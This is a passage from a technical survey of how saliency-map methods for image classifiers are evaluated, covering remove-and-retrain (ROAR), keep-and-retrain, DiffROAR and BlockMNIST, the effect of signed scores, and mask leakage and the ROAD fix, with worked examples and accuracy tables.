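The inference from unchanged accuracy is better when an input is related to the class in a way the model can't use, as when the relation is nonlinear and the model is linear. The retrained model has the same design and can't use the relation either, so ROAR correctly gives no credit for finding that input. This works for anything a whole family of networks can't do. It doesn't help with the decoy digits, because the original network could have learned to read the digit but didn't.

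Their second reply is to measure accuracy at several removal levels. Map A still does worse, because it ties with B at one and three deletions and loses at two, so any average over the levels also favours B. The sharp fall under map B does show that x₁ and x₂ form a redundant set, as Hooker and colleagues hoped the extra levels would, but it can't show which of the two the model was using.

The third reply does resolve the example. Hooker and colleagues warn that ROAR behaves differently for models that explicitly select features, for instance through L1 regularization, a penalty on the size of a model's weights that pushes many of them to exactly zero. For such models, they advise that before any retraining, the inputs the model is known to ignore should be blanked out, which in the example means x₂ and x₃. The first deletion under maps A and B then removes x₁ and drops accuracy to 50%,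 while the first deletion under map C changes nothing. ROAR therefore correctly ranks A and B equal and C below them.

In their response to the NeurIPS reviewers, Hooker and colleagues said that this step makes ROAR more reliable, and that their own networks did not use L1 regularization. But the step requires knowing which inputs the model ignores. In a linear model, these are the inputs with zero weights, but nobody has such a list for a ResNet-50.

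*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) develops a test for text models that recomputes the ranking after each retraining, which would also remove the arbitrary tie. Once x₁ is gone, the retrained model can only use x₂, so x₂ ranks next. But this new ranking explains the retrained model rather than the original one.

The defence of remove-and-retrain for ordinary image networks rests on the claim that these networks don't ignore informative inputs. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* notes the warning about redundancy and adds that no such case turned up in practice. This is weak reassurance, because without a known right answer, a faithful map that scores poorly because of redundancy looks the same as a bad map, and it's not clear how anyone would have noticed the difference.

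Many pixels in a photograph carry the same information, as the random deletions on ImageNet showed. Whether ROAR is informative about the model as well as the data therefore depends on how evenly the trained network uses those pixels. If it uses nearly all of them a little, the pixels that carry class information are roughly the ones the network uses, and ROAR is a reasonable guide to both. If it relies on a few and ignores the rest, as with the corner decoy, ROAR can give a good score to a map that misidentifies the pixels the network uses.

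### Importance to a model and importance in the data

In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) distinguish model-centric attribution, which concerns the features that matter to a specific model, from data-centric attribution, which concerns how informative the features are regardless of the model. They point out that the two can differ because a model may use only some of the informative features, and an overfitted model may use features that are generally uninformative.

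ROAR can also give a faithful map a poor score when the explained model is overfitted. Suppose a network has memorised a meaningless speck in the background of its training pictures. A faithful map ranks the speck highly, but a new network trained without the speck still does well, so the map scores poorly. Yet the map has found the kind of fault that people look for when they use saliency maps for debugging.

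Gevaert and colleagues conclude that ROAR can only assess attributions that are specific to the data, because a retrained network can find and use other parts of the image. They wanted to compare methods that explain a particular model, so they left ROAR out of their benchmark. They also doubted that retraining makes the deleted pixels uninformative, since the shape of the deleted region may be a clue. Their conclusion is perhaps too strong. If the explained network uses most of the information available in the data, a score about the data is indirect evidence about the network, but nobody can tell from the score alone whether the network does this.

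In *GANMEX*, Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021), a group at Amazon, made the same distinction but ran both kinds of test. They describe the deletion test as measuring the particular model, and ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the dataset's key features. They propose choosing a baseline by training an image generator to turn a picture into a similar, realistic picture of another class, so that a saliency map can show why a digit is a 0 and not a 6.

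One experiment scored ten combinations of method and baseline on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, using both the deletion test and ROAR. Integrated Gradients with the generated baseline came first on the deletion test and sixth on ROAR. Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from real training images, came second on the deletion test and seventh on ROAR. Occlusion, which replaces one pixel at a time and records the change in output, came third on the deletion test and first on ROAR when it used the generated baseline.

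Ranking all ten methods by the area measured over the whole deletion curve in each test gives a rank correlation of 0.50 between the two tests. The tests order the methods differently, but the difference between model and data may not be the whole reason. For ROAR, Shih and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each pair of digits and measured accuracy, while their deletion test tracked the gap between two class scores in one fixed network. The comparison also uses only one small dataset.

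Despite this objection, Sarpong and Commey still listed ROAR and its keep-and-retrain counterpart under faithfulness in July 2026, calling them "one of the more defensible" criteria because they control for distribution shift. They say a faithful map should cause a much larger drop in accuracy than random deletion does, but Map A in the example is faithful and causes a smaller one. Controlling for distribution shift gives good reason to believe that a drop in accuracy reflects lost information, but it doesn't show whether the original model was using that information.

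### A retraining test aimed at informative pixels

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) use retraining to test whether the pixels with the largest gradients are discriminative, meaning that they help to tell the classes apart. Retraining is better suited to this question. They rank pixels by the absolute value of the gradient.

They start from what they call predictive power, which is the best accuracy that any network of a given design can reach on images that keep only a chosen set of pixels. The definition involves the pixels, the labels and the network design, and makes no mention of the network that produced the ranking. To estimate it they keep the chosen pixels, set the rest to zero and train a new network. Their score compares the two ends of a ranking:

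DiffROAR(k) = (accuracy from the top k% of pixels) − (accuracy from the bottom k%)

A positive value means that the highly ranked pixels carry more class information than the low-ranked ones. A random ranking gives zero on average. If the value is negative, the method has ranked the more useful pixels lower. Shah and colleagues argue that ROAR isn't enough for their purpose because it tests only one end of the ranking.

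Comparing the two ends of the ranking doesn't fix the redundancy problem. With one pixel kept in the three-pixel example, map A scores zero because x₁ at the top and x₂ at the bottom are equally useful. Maps B and C both score 50 points, even though C is wrong about the model. These scores are fine as answers about the data, since map A does put a useful pixel last.

Shah and colleagues ran the test on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and a version of ImageNet with 80,000 images in ten broad groups. They averaged five runs for each network and value of k. Some networks had ordinary training and others had adversarial training, which trains a network on images with small changes designed to fool it so that it learns to resist them.

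For ordinary networks the result depended on the dataset:

| Dataset | Network | DiffROAR for ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | small fully connected network | positive at every k below 100% |
| Fashion MNIST | small fully connected network | no better than random for most k |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | negative for k below 40% |
| ImageNet, ten groups | ResNet-18 | negative for k below 40% |

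On both sets of natural photographs, a new network learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest. This result, from smaller datasets and a different comparison, agrees with the poor ROAR scores that Hooker and colleagues reported for the plain gradient.

The adversarially trained networks did considerably better. On SVHN and Fashion MNIST, their scores were positive at every k below 100%. For CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet subset, Shah and colleagues say only that the large gradients marked the discriminative pixels "reasonably well". Stronger adversarial training raised the scores on all four datasets. On SVHN, with 10% of the pixels kept, the adversarially trained networks scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher than the ordinary ones. Because the gradient formula was the same throughout, its score depends on how the network was trained, and a ranking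 of methods made on ordinary networks may not hold for adversarially trained ones.

Shah and colleagues also repeated the CIFAR-10 test with random noise in place of zeros, and the results didn't change. Without retraining, they got broadly similar results, but these were less consistent across network designs, particularly when they kept few pixels.

### Checking the result where the answer is known

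Retraining alone couldn't show whether the gradient maps were unfaithful. Shah and colleagues call the lack of ground truth a key shortcoming of the ROAR framework, so they built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew which pixels were informative and which ones the network used. Each image stacks two square blocks in random order. One holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other holds a patch of lines that is the same for both classes.

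The networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, so they must have been using the digit. Shah and colleagues also set every pixel of the patterned block to zero, and the predictions stayed the same on almost every image. In this dataset the digit is both the informative block and the one the networks use, so a saliency map that favours the patterned block is wrong whether importance means being informative in the data or being used by the model.

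Gradient maps highlighted both blocks for the ordinary networks but only the digit for the adversarially trained ones. This is the study's best evidence against the plain gradient, because the model-versus-data objection doesn't apply to it.

Shah and colleagues suggest that the cause is "feature leakage", meaning that the gradient for one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. They tested this with a second version of the data in which the digit is always at the top. Gradient maps from ordinary networks trained on that version highlighted the digit and left the patterned block dark. Changing only whether the digit's position varied made the same method, on the same kind of network, accurate instead of misleading.

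They also proved a version of the claim for a simplified dataset. Each example is divided into blocks, and the class signal sits in one block chosen at random from the first half, with weak noise everywhere else. For an extremely wide network with one hidden layer, they showed that some classifier with the widest possible margin between the classes has a gradient of equal size on every block in the first half and zero on the second half. With ten blocks, the first five get equal scores, so the gradient identifies the blocks where the signal can appear but not the one that holds it in a given example.

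The gradient's behaviour here can be defended. If someone drew part of a digit in the patterned block, the network's output would probably change, and the gradient measures that kind of sensitivity. Shah and colleagues grant that the behaviour seems natural in hindsight, but they object that a person reading the heatmap would wrongly conclude that the pattern itself mattered to the decision.

BlockMNIST can't show how often ROAR goes wrong, because Shah and colleagues designed it so that the informative pixels are the same ones the model uses. On real photographs, they still have to assume that a network retrained on altered images learns the same features as the original. They call this assumption the major limitation of both ROAR and DiffROAR, and support it with studies in which separately trained networks of the same design learned similar features.

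That support is more limited than it seems, because ROAR changes the pictures between training runs. Networks trained twice on the same pictures may well learn the same things, but in the three-pixel example, a model trained without x₁ cannot learn what the first model learned.

Another stated limit of ROAR involves a dataset in which every feature is positive for one class and negative for the other. A model trained on it might use only one feature or all of them, but ROAR would give every ranking the same score until the last feature was removed.

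## Did the sign of the scores make standard methods lose to random guessing?

The gap between model and data can explain why a faithful map might get a mediocre ROAR score, but it doesn't easily explain why three popular methods with very different formulas all did worse than chance. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Yi Cai and three colleagues trace the problem to the order in which ROAR deletes pixels. Many saliency methods produce signed scores, and a negative score is supposed to mean that the pixel counted against the predicted class. ROAR deletes the highest-scoring pixels first, so it deletes strongly negative pixels last, even though they may have affected the prediction more than almost any others.

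Suppose an image has ten pixels with the scores 5, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1, −3 and −6. The −6 pixel had the largest effect. ROAR deletes pixels from the highest score to the lowest, so when 90% are gone, only the −6 pixel is left. The new network trains on the pixel that mattered most to the old one, so its accuracy stays high and the map does badly on the test. A random ranking would leave that pixel in only one image out of ten.

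This fits the 2019 results, in which the base methods fell further behind the random ranking as more pixels were deleted. Guided Backprop beat the random ranking only when 10% of pixels were deleted, before the remaining pixels were concentrated among the most negative scores.

### Why negative pixels give away the class

Cai and colleagues call a group of pixels secondary evidence for a class if it carries information about that class but more about another. In one of their MNIST examples, the pixels that remain after ROAR in a picture of a 7 form a 1, and in another, those that remain from a 9 form a 4. Their first theorem is that the mutual information between secondary evidence and the class increases after the deletion.

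Suppose that ten digits are equally common and that a certain stroke appears in every 1 and in half of the 7s. Before deletion, a picture with the stroke has a one in three chance of being a 7. In the 1s, the stroke supports the predicted class, so it gets a positive score and is deleted. In the 7s, it counts as evidence for a 1, so it gets a negative score and stays. After deletion, every picture that still has the stroke is a 7. The mutual information between the stroke and whether the picture is a 7 rises from 0.06 to 0.19 bits.

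The published proof uses a first-order approximation and assumes that the shared feature is more common than the class itself. The conclusion holds without either of these as long as the feature is more common inside the class than outside it, because removing it from all the other classes then makes it a better sign of the class. A bigger simplification is the assumption that the scores are always positive in one class and negative in the other. The theorem extends a concern about two-class problems to many classes. Cai and colleagues credit that concern to the work behind *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019).

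### How a helpful pixel gets a negative score

A map that gives negative scores to parts of the object may be a bad map, but the second theorem describes a case where it isn't. Most classifiers end with a softmax, which turns the raw class scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A pixel can raise the raw score of the right class and still lower that class's probability if it raises the scores of rival classes more.

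If the raw scores are 2 for "gazelle" and 1 for "impala", the gazelle's probability is 73%. A pixel on the horn that adds 0.5 to the gazelle's score and 1 to the impala's raises them to 2.5 and 2, which lowers the gazelle's probability to 62%. A method that correctly explains this probability must give the pixel a negative score, although a map that explains the gazelle's raw score would give it a positive one.

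Gradients can also be negative for a reason unrelated to rival classes. Smilkov and colleagues pointed out that a dark ball on a bright background tends to have a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background a positive one, because the sign depends on whether brightening the pixel would raise the class score. On MNIST, where the digits are always white, a positive gradient does indicate support for the class, but on ImageNet Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures from absolute values. So it's hard to justify ranking ImageNet pixels by signed gradients.

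*Explainable AI for Trees*, which concerns models built from decision trees, handled this more cleanly in its own benchmark. When its tests rank features by signed score, they measure whether the model's output goes up or down. When they rank by absolute score, they measure accuracy, because removing features by the size of their effect isn't meant to push the output in either direction. ROAR ranks by signed score but measures accuracy. None of the tree benchmark's 21 metrics involves retraining, which its designers left out "after extensive consideration" because it can mislead in certain situations.

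### Retraining on both ends of the ranking

Cai and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to keep ROAR but rank by magnitude, ignoring the sign. The other is keep-and-retrain, which they prefer because magnitude ranking still suffers when redundant pixels get low scores. They compared the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL10 (small photographs in ten classes), with a different network for each. On intact images the networks reached 99.04%, 94.43% and 80.91%. These are the accuracies after retraining with 90% of the pixels gone, averaged over five runs:

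| Test | Dataset | Random | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR (lower is better) | MNIST | 78.62 | 88.93 | 89.30 | 97.02 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 63.34 | 74.05 | 84.16 | 79.54 |
| | STL10 | 60.19 | 62.16 | 65.85 | 60.66 |
| Keep-and-retrain (higher is better) | MNIST | 78.62 | 94.38 | 97.34 | 98.99 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 63.34 | 72.58 | 83.45 | 83.86 |
| | STL10 | 60.19 | 60.42 | 62.71 | 71.99 |

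Under ROAR, every method did worse than the random ranking on every dataset, as in 2019, though on STL10 the gap for Integrated Gradients was smaller than the variation between runs. Under keep-and-retrain, every method matched or beat the random ranking, and Integrated Gradients came first each time.

The formula for Integrated Gradients explains much of its apparently poor MNIST result of 97.02%. The method multiplies by the difference between a pixel and its baseline, so with a black baseline, every pixel in a digit's black background scores exactly zero. All of the negative scores are therefore on the strokes, and ROAR deletes those pixels last.

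The earlier paper *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* shows the same effect. When the top-ranked half of the pixels is removed from its example images, the main object stays visible if the ranking comes from the plain gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. The paper drew the opposite conclusion, taking this as a sign that Integrated Gradients performs poorly despite its axioms. If the sign explanation is right, the object stays visible because its pixels with negative scores have not been removed.

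In one example with Integrated Gradients, Cai and colleagues report that accuracy was 1.8 points higher than with random deletion under ROAR, 22.63 points higher under keep-and-retrain and 6.06 points lower under magnitude-ranked ROAR. So when the ranking ignores the sign, Integrated Gradients does beat chance at deleting useful pixels, but modestly.

### Training only the last layer

Cai and colleagues reduce the computation that ROAR needs by briefly fine-tuning the existing network instead of retraining from scratch. Their fastest version trains only the final layer, which converts the network's internal features into class scores. It uses 10% of the training images and 10% of the training epochs, which makes it about 100 times faster than keep-and-retrain.

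Freezing the other layers also partly answers the complaint that ROAR evaluates the data. The frozen layers come from the network that the map explains, and they can't learn to use pixels that it ignored. But they also can't adapt to images that are mostly blank. On CIFAR-10 with a random 90% of the pixels removed, full retraining reached 63.34% accuracy and final-layer training reached 19.12%. The difference comes from information that was still in the images but that the frozen layers couldn't extract. Freezing therefore brings back most of the distribution shift that ROAR was meant to remove.

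For ImageNet they ran the final-layer test twice for each method, once keeping the pixels with the highest signed scores and once deleting the pixels with the largest magnitudes. The summary score is the area between the two accuracy curves, over deletion fractions from 10% to 90%. A random ranking scores zero. They tested ResNet-50 and Swin-T, an image network based on the transformer design:

| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
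|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient times input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected Gradients | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Integrated Gradients with noise on the path | 30.07 | 30.05 |

The published version calls the Swin-T result for Integrated Gradients a "performance collapse" and offers two possible causes. The first is saturation, which Integrated Gradients can't correct if the output is flat along most of the line from the baseline to the image. The second is cancellation between features. For f = (x₁ − x₂)² at the point (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives both inputs a score of zero because the gradient is zero all along the line, even though changing either one alone changes the output.

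They suggest that noise on the path fixes the second problem by averaging over many routes, but it doesn't in their own example. The slope in x₁ at a noisy point is twice the difference between the two noise terms, which averages to zero. The noise clearly helps on Swin-T, but this example doesn't show why.

### Is the argument circular?

Cai and colleagues predict in advance that Integrated Gradients should beat SmoothGrad because it has an explicit baseline, and that SmoothGrad should beat the plain gradient because it is less noisy. They count it in the test's favour when keep-and-retrain produces this order, but when Integrated Gradients fails on Swin-T, they look for the fault in Integrated Gradients. If they interpret every result this way, no result could count against the test.

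The expectation is also weaker than it sounds, because completeness determines what the scores add up to and has no bearing on how well a new network learns from the top tenth of the pixels. Integrated Gradients has a further advantage in this test because its baseline is also the replacement value. Picard and colleagues proved that this kind of match makes it the optimal method for linear models. Cai and colleagues reply that scores from a baseline method only have meaning relative to that baseline, so deleting with any other value would bias the test. That argument is fair for Integrated Gradients but less so for SmoothGrad, which has no baseline.

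Their first theorem also applies to keep-and-retrain. In the example with the shared stroke, keeping the highest scores keeps the stroke in the 1s and deletes it from the 7s. The stroke used to indicate a 1 two times out of three, and now it always does. This extra information raises accuracy again, but in this test higher accuracy counts in the method's favour. The effect is closely related to mask leakage, where the outline of the deleted pixels reveals the class. On MNIST, Integrated Gradients reached 98.99% accuracy with a tenth of the pixels, almost the same as on intact images, and nobody has measured how much of that accuracy comes from the map rather than the leak.

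Keeping the pixels with the highest signed scores also doesn't remove the sign problem at every deletion fraction, because the pixels with the most negative scores are deleted first. On ResNet-50, deleting the 10% of pixels ranked least important left final-layer accuracy at 53.80% for the plain gradient and 50.53% for SmoothGrad, compared with 60.92% for random deletion. SmoothGrad did not beat the random ranking until 70% of the pixels were deleted.

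The scheme can produce negative results, since Integrated Gradients failed it and Cai and colleagues reported the failure. The three methods also ranked in the same order in all nine combinations of dataset and keep-style test, while under ROAR their order changed between datasets. A shared bias would produce the same consistency, though. In their March 2026 slides, Cai and colleagues conclude that "most explainers are reliable", which is more than the table above supports. On Swin-T, two of the six methods score within four points of a random ranking and another scores below it.

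### What the 2019 numbers show about signs

The diagnosis can be right even if the proposed test has these problems, and the best independent evidence for it is in the original study. Hooker and colleagues ran keep-and-retrain on all 18 estimators. They called it "a far weaker discriminator" than ROAR because the accuracies fell in a narrow range, and concluded that finding pixels worth keeping is an easier task.

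Cai and colleagues think this comparison mixed two kinds of scores. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad never produce negative numbers, so for them ROAR already ranks by magnitude. The base methods have signed scores, and the leftover pixels with negative scores hurt their results. Putting both kinds in one chart makes ROAR look better at telling methods apart than it is, and makes keep-and-retrain look weak by comparison.

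The published accuracies allow a check, because ROAR at 90% leaves the lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels and keep-and-retrain at 10% leaves the highest-ranked tenth:

| Ranking | Birdsnap, highest tenth | Birdsnap, lowest tenth | Food-101, highest tenth | Food-101, lowest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.24 | 38.12 | 68.13 | 68.37 |
| Plain gradient | 57.51 | 56.08 | 78.82 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 62.64 | 60.30 | 82.35 | 80.87 |
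| SmoothGrad on gradients | 64.64 | 65.02 | 83.30 | 83.14 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients | 55.32 | 12.40 | 73.05 | 8.34 |

For the three signed methods, the top and bottom tenths of the ranking are almost equally useful, and both are far better than a random tenth. The maps do find informative pixels, but they put about as many at the bottom of the ranking as at the top. This strongly supports the diagnosis, without assuming which method ought to win. It also explains why SmoothGrad did so badly under ROAR. Its top and bottom tenths are both more informative than the plain gradient's, so it scores better than the plain gradient when the test keeps the top pixels and worse when the test keeps the bottom ones.

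The results also support Cai and colleagues' explanation of the narrow range. Depending on the dataset, the spread among the three base methods is 3.4 to 5.1 points with keep-and-retrain at 10% and 3.6 to 5.2 points with ROAR at 90%, so the two tests separate signed methods about equally well.

The table gives less support to keep-and-retrain as a measure of whether the signs are right, since a map with all its signs flipped would have scored nearly as well. Cai and colleagues suggest a check, that a good method's top pixels should give higher accuracy than its bottom ones. In their experiments, Integrated Gradients passes on all three datasets, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad pass only on MNIST. By the reasoning of Smilkov and colleagues, MNIST is the only one of the three where the sign of a gradient has a fixed meaning.

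### What is left over for SmoothGrad-Squared

Ignoring the signs of the scores helps the base methods, but not enough to make them as good as SmoothGrad-Squared. Hooker and colleagues had already tested this by squaring each map's scores before ranking them, which gives the same order as taking absolute values. Squaring helped every base method. The largest gain they mention was 8.43 points, for Guided Backprop with 90% of the pixels deleted. On ImageNet or Food-101, a gain of that size would put Guided Backprop between one and two points ahead of the random ranking. Overall, the squared base methods beat the random ranking only slightly.

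SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients beat random guessing by 52 points on ImageNet. The sign therefore accounts only for the step from slightly worse than chance to slightly better. The remaining 50 points or so come from averaging the squares over noisy copies of the image. Cai and colleagues don't explain why this averaging helps, because they didn't test SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad.

Keep-and-retrain and ROAR rank Integrated Gradients and its SmoothGrad-Squared version in opposite orders, so which one looks better depends on the test. With the top tenth of the pixels kept, plain Integrated Gradients beat the squared version by 62.64% to 55.89% on Birdsnap and by 82.35% to 72.93% on Food-101. Under ROAR, the squared version won on the same datasets by 45 and 53 points.

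*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* has the only direct comparison of signed and absolute rankings outside images. It uses two tabular datasets, one of house prices in Bangalore and one of electron collisions at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. The signed ranking was included as a control. The absolute ranking should have beaten it because the error measure ignores direction, but the signed ranking did nearly as well. This is weak evidence against the explanation that sign caused the losses to random guessing, because on these data the loss grew almost linearly as features were removed, whichever ranking set the order. Half of the 16 collision variables can be computed from the others, so there was little for any ranking to be based on.

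Smoothness is one possible explanation for the missing 50 points. In the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, the three methods that did badly under ROAR all have signed scores, while the four that did well have scores that are never negative. That fits an explanation based on sign, but smoothing the InputIBA maps improved their ROAR result without changing any signs. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, while the base methods remove scattered pixels, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* reports that ROAR favours blurry masks in general.

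## Can the outline of the removed pixels give away the answer?

Retraining lets a new network adapt to grey patches, but the network can also learn to identify the class from the patches' shapes. If the patches in pictures of dogs tend to have a different shape from those in pictures of trucks, the network can tell the two classes apart with little help from the remaining pixels. This problem is called mask leakage. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) analysed it in detail and proposed a fix.

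In one example, a network has to say whether an object is in the left or right half of a picture. A good saliency method marks the object, so ROAR blanks out the half that contains it. With the object gone, accuracy should fall to chance, which is 50%. But the retrained network can tell the answer from which half is blank, so it still gets nearly every picture right, and the good saliency map gets a terrible score.

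In keep-and-retrain, the same leak raises a method's score. Rong and colleagues imagine a useless map that leads the test to blank out the top of the picture for one class and the bottom for the other. The retrained network classifies each picture by the position of the blank, so accuracy stays high and the map gets a perfect score.

### Separating the mask from the pixels

Rong and colleagues measure the leak with mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With two equally common classes, learning the class provides 1 bit. If an altered picture holds half a bit about the class, the best possible classifier is right between 75% and 89% of the time. More information almost always means higher accuracy, so they use mutual information as a stand-in for accuracy.

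Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the altered picture that the new network sees. Then

I(x′;C) = I(C;x′|M) + I(C;M) − I(C;M|x′)

where the vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". The left side is the information that determines the test result. The equation holds because the picture and the mask together contain a fixed amount of information about the class, which comes out the same whether one counts the mask first or the picture first.

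The feature information, I(C;x′|M), is what the altered picture adds about C once the mask is known, and it is the quantity Rong and colleagues want to measure. The mask information, I(C;M), is the information about C in the mask alone. The correction I(C;M|x′), which they call the "mitigator", is what the mask still adds about C once the altered picture is known.

In the left-or-right task with grey blanks, the mask information is 1 bit. The feature information is zero, because someone who knows the mask already knows the class. The correction is also zero, because anyone looking at the picture can see the blank. The total is 1 bit, all from the mask, so accuracy is perfect.

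Filling the gap with matching background instead would make every picture look like the same empty scene. The mask would still carry 1 bit of information about the class, but nobody could work out the mask from the picture, so the correction would also be 1 bit and the total would be zero. Accuracy would correctly fall to 50%. The repair therefore aims to hide the mask, but it can't do so completely when the mask and the remaining pixels both carry information about the class, because they then share at least some of that information.

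### A network that sees only the mask

To find out how much real masks reveal, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 masks alone. The masks showed which pixels a saliency method had marked for deletion, but none of the photographs' colours. They tested masks from Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, each alone and with the three noise recipes.

A network trained on the masks from Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the same kind of network trained on the full photographs. A small network trained to find the deleted pixels in the altered pictures made almost no mistakes when those pixels were filled with the average colour. The correction term was therefore close to zero and did not offset the leak through the masks.

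This shows that a retrained network could get most of its accuracy from the mask, though it may rely on the mask less than that, because the remaining pixels may hold much of the same information. The repaired version of the test gives a better idea of how much the mask adds to accuracy.

### Remove and debias

The repair, which Rong and colleagues call ROAD (remove and debias), works as follows.

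1. Rank the pixels of each test picture with the saliency method and delete a chosen fraction, starting from either end of the ranking.
2. For each deleted pixel, write an equation that sets it to a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours get a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each, which adds up to 1.
3. Solve all the equations together. If two adjacent pixels are both missing, each one appears in the other's equation.
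4. Add a little random noise to the filled-in values (standard deviation 0.1), so that a network can't spot them by checking whether they are exact averages.
5. Run the original network on the filled pictures, without retraining, and measure its accuracy.

If the direct neighbours of a missing pixel all have the value 0.6 and the diagonal ones all have 0.3, the pixel becomes 0.5 plus noise. This works because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. On CIFAR-10, the correlation is 0.89 between direct neighbours and 0.82 between diagonal ones.

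Rong and colleagues ran every combination of fill and retraining, so the effect of each step is visible. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent, after deleting the top-ranked pixels according to Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad:

| Pixels deleted | Average colour, retrained (ROAR) | Average colour, not retrained | Neighbour fill, retrained | Neighbour fill, not retrained (ROAD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
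| 10% | 74.94 | 44.06 | 69.72 | 67.66 |
| 50% | 74.95 | 14.67 | 67.52 | 45.63 |
| 90% | 65.18 | 10.90 | 60.37 | 24.55 |

Under ROAR, the retrained network did as well with half the pixels deleted as with a tenth deleted. Changing the fill lowered the retrained accuracy by 5 to 7 points. The filled values come from the remaining pixels, the mask and noise, so the fill can't add class information, and the drop is a rough estimate of how much the visible outline added to accuracy. That is much less than the mask-only result might suggest. Either the remaining pixels carry most of the class information, or the retrained network can still partly detect the mask. Filled pixels were much harder for the detection network to identify, but Rong and colleagues don't say that it failed.

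Skipping retraining saves nearly all of the computation. Evaluating one method took about 3,900 seconds with ROAR and 33 seconds with ROAD on the same hardware. Without retraining, the test also runs on the network that the map explains, which avoids the objection that ROAR evaluates the data rather than that network.

Researchers still use ROAD to check for leakage. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), which proposes a new saliency method, uses ROAD alongside the usual insertion and deletion tests on three ImageNet classifiers.

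### What does agreement between tests prove?

Rong and colleagues' main evidence for ROAD is that it makes different versions of the test agree. To measure this agreement, they ranked their eight methods at each deletion fraction and computed rank correlations between the versions.

With the average colour and retraining, the ranking from deleting the most important pixels first had a correlation of −0.01 with the ranking from deleting the least important first. With the neighbour fill, this rose to 0.61. The neighbour fill also raised the correlation between results with and without retraining, from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels went first and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least important did. Rong and colleagues concluded that there was no longer any reason to retrain.

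Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad shows what changed. Among the four versions of Integrated Gradients, it came last under ROAR and first under keep-and-retrain, as one would expect if its masks leak the most. With the neighbour fill it came first in both. The new order put VarGrad last, although VarGrad had been one of the two big winners in 2019. (Even with the average colour, plain Integrated Gradients beat VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared under ROAR on CIFAR-10, which already disagrees with the 2019 results on larger pictures.)

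Rong and colleagues' appendix makes the case for agreement look weaker. They repeated the study on Food-101, training over 1,000 networks, and also tried a third fill, an image generator that invents plausible content for the gaps. These are the correlations between the two removal orders:

| Dataset and test | Average colour | Neighbour fill | Image generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
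| CIFAR-10, not retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 | −0.07 |
| Food-101, retrained | −0.26 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Food-101, not retrained | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.44 |

ROAD itself uses the neighbour fill without retraining. The rankings from its two removal orders don't agree at all on Food-101. They agree better when the removed pixels are filled with the average colour. Rong and colleagues point out that the accuracy curves on this dataset lie close together, so small differences can reorder the methods.

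On CIFAR-10, the image generator hid the mask best of the three fills. If leakage were the main cause of the disagreement, the generator should have produced the most agreement, but it produced less than the neighbour fill. This could be because it added patterns that were not in the original photographs and worked poorly when many pixels were missing. If so, agreement depends on several properties of the fill, and a rise in agreement doesn't measure how much leakage has been removed.

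Two tests can also agree and both be wrong. In the two-input example at the start, the two removal orders agreed, but changing the replacement value changed the winner. Both orders use the same map, model and replacement value, so they can share a bias.

The agreement between retraining and not retraining held up better on Food-101, at 0.81 in both orders. But the agreement is only in how the methods rank, and accuracy still differed widely. With half the CIFAR-10 pixels deleted and filled from their neighbours, the original network was 22 points less accurate than the retrained one in the table above, and with 90% deleted it was 36 points less accurate. Much of the distribution shift that retraining was meant to remove is therefore still there without retraining, though in these tests it had little effect on the ranking.

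Perfect agreement between the two removal orders may not be the right goal. Rong and colleagues allow that one order might measure how well a method finds the important pixels and the other how well it finds the irrelevant ones, and a method could be better at one than the other. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* objects to replacement values that differ from a method's baseline, and this objection also applies to ROAD's fill.

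### Would a perfect fill stop the leak?

*Hide&Seek* (2026), which trains a network to select the features that explain a prediction, defines the ideal fill as one that draws the missing values from their true distribution given the values that remain. The filled inputs then have the same distribution as the originals, so a network can't tell them apart, and the paper concludes that leakage becomes impossible.

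This argument assumes that the features to keep are fixed in advance, but a saliency method chooses them after seeing the input. Suppose the input is three independent fair coin flips, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the label is x₁. A saliency map keeps x₂ when it matches the label and x₃ otherwise. Fresh coin flips replace the other two values, which is the ideal fill because the original flips are independent.

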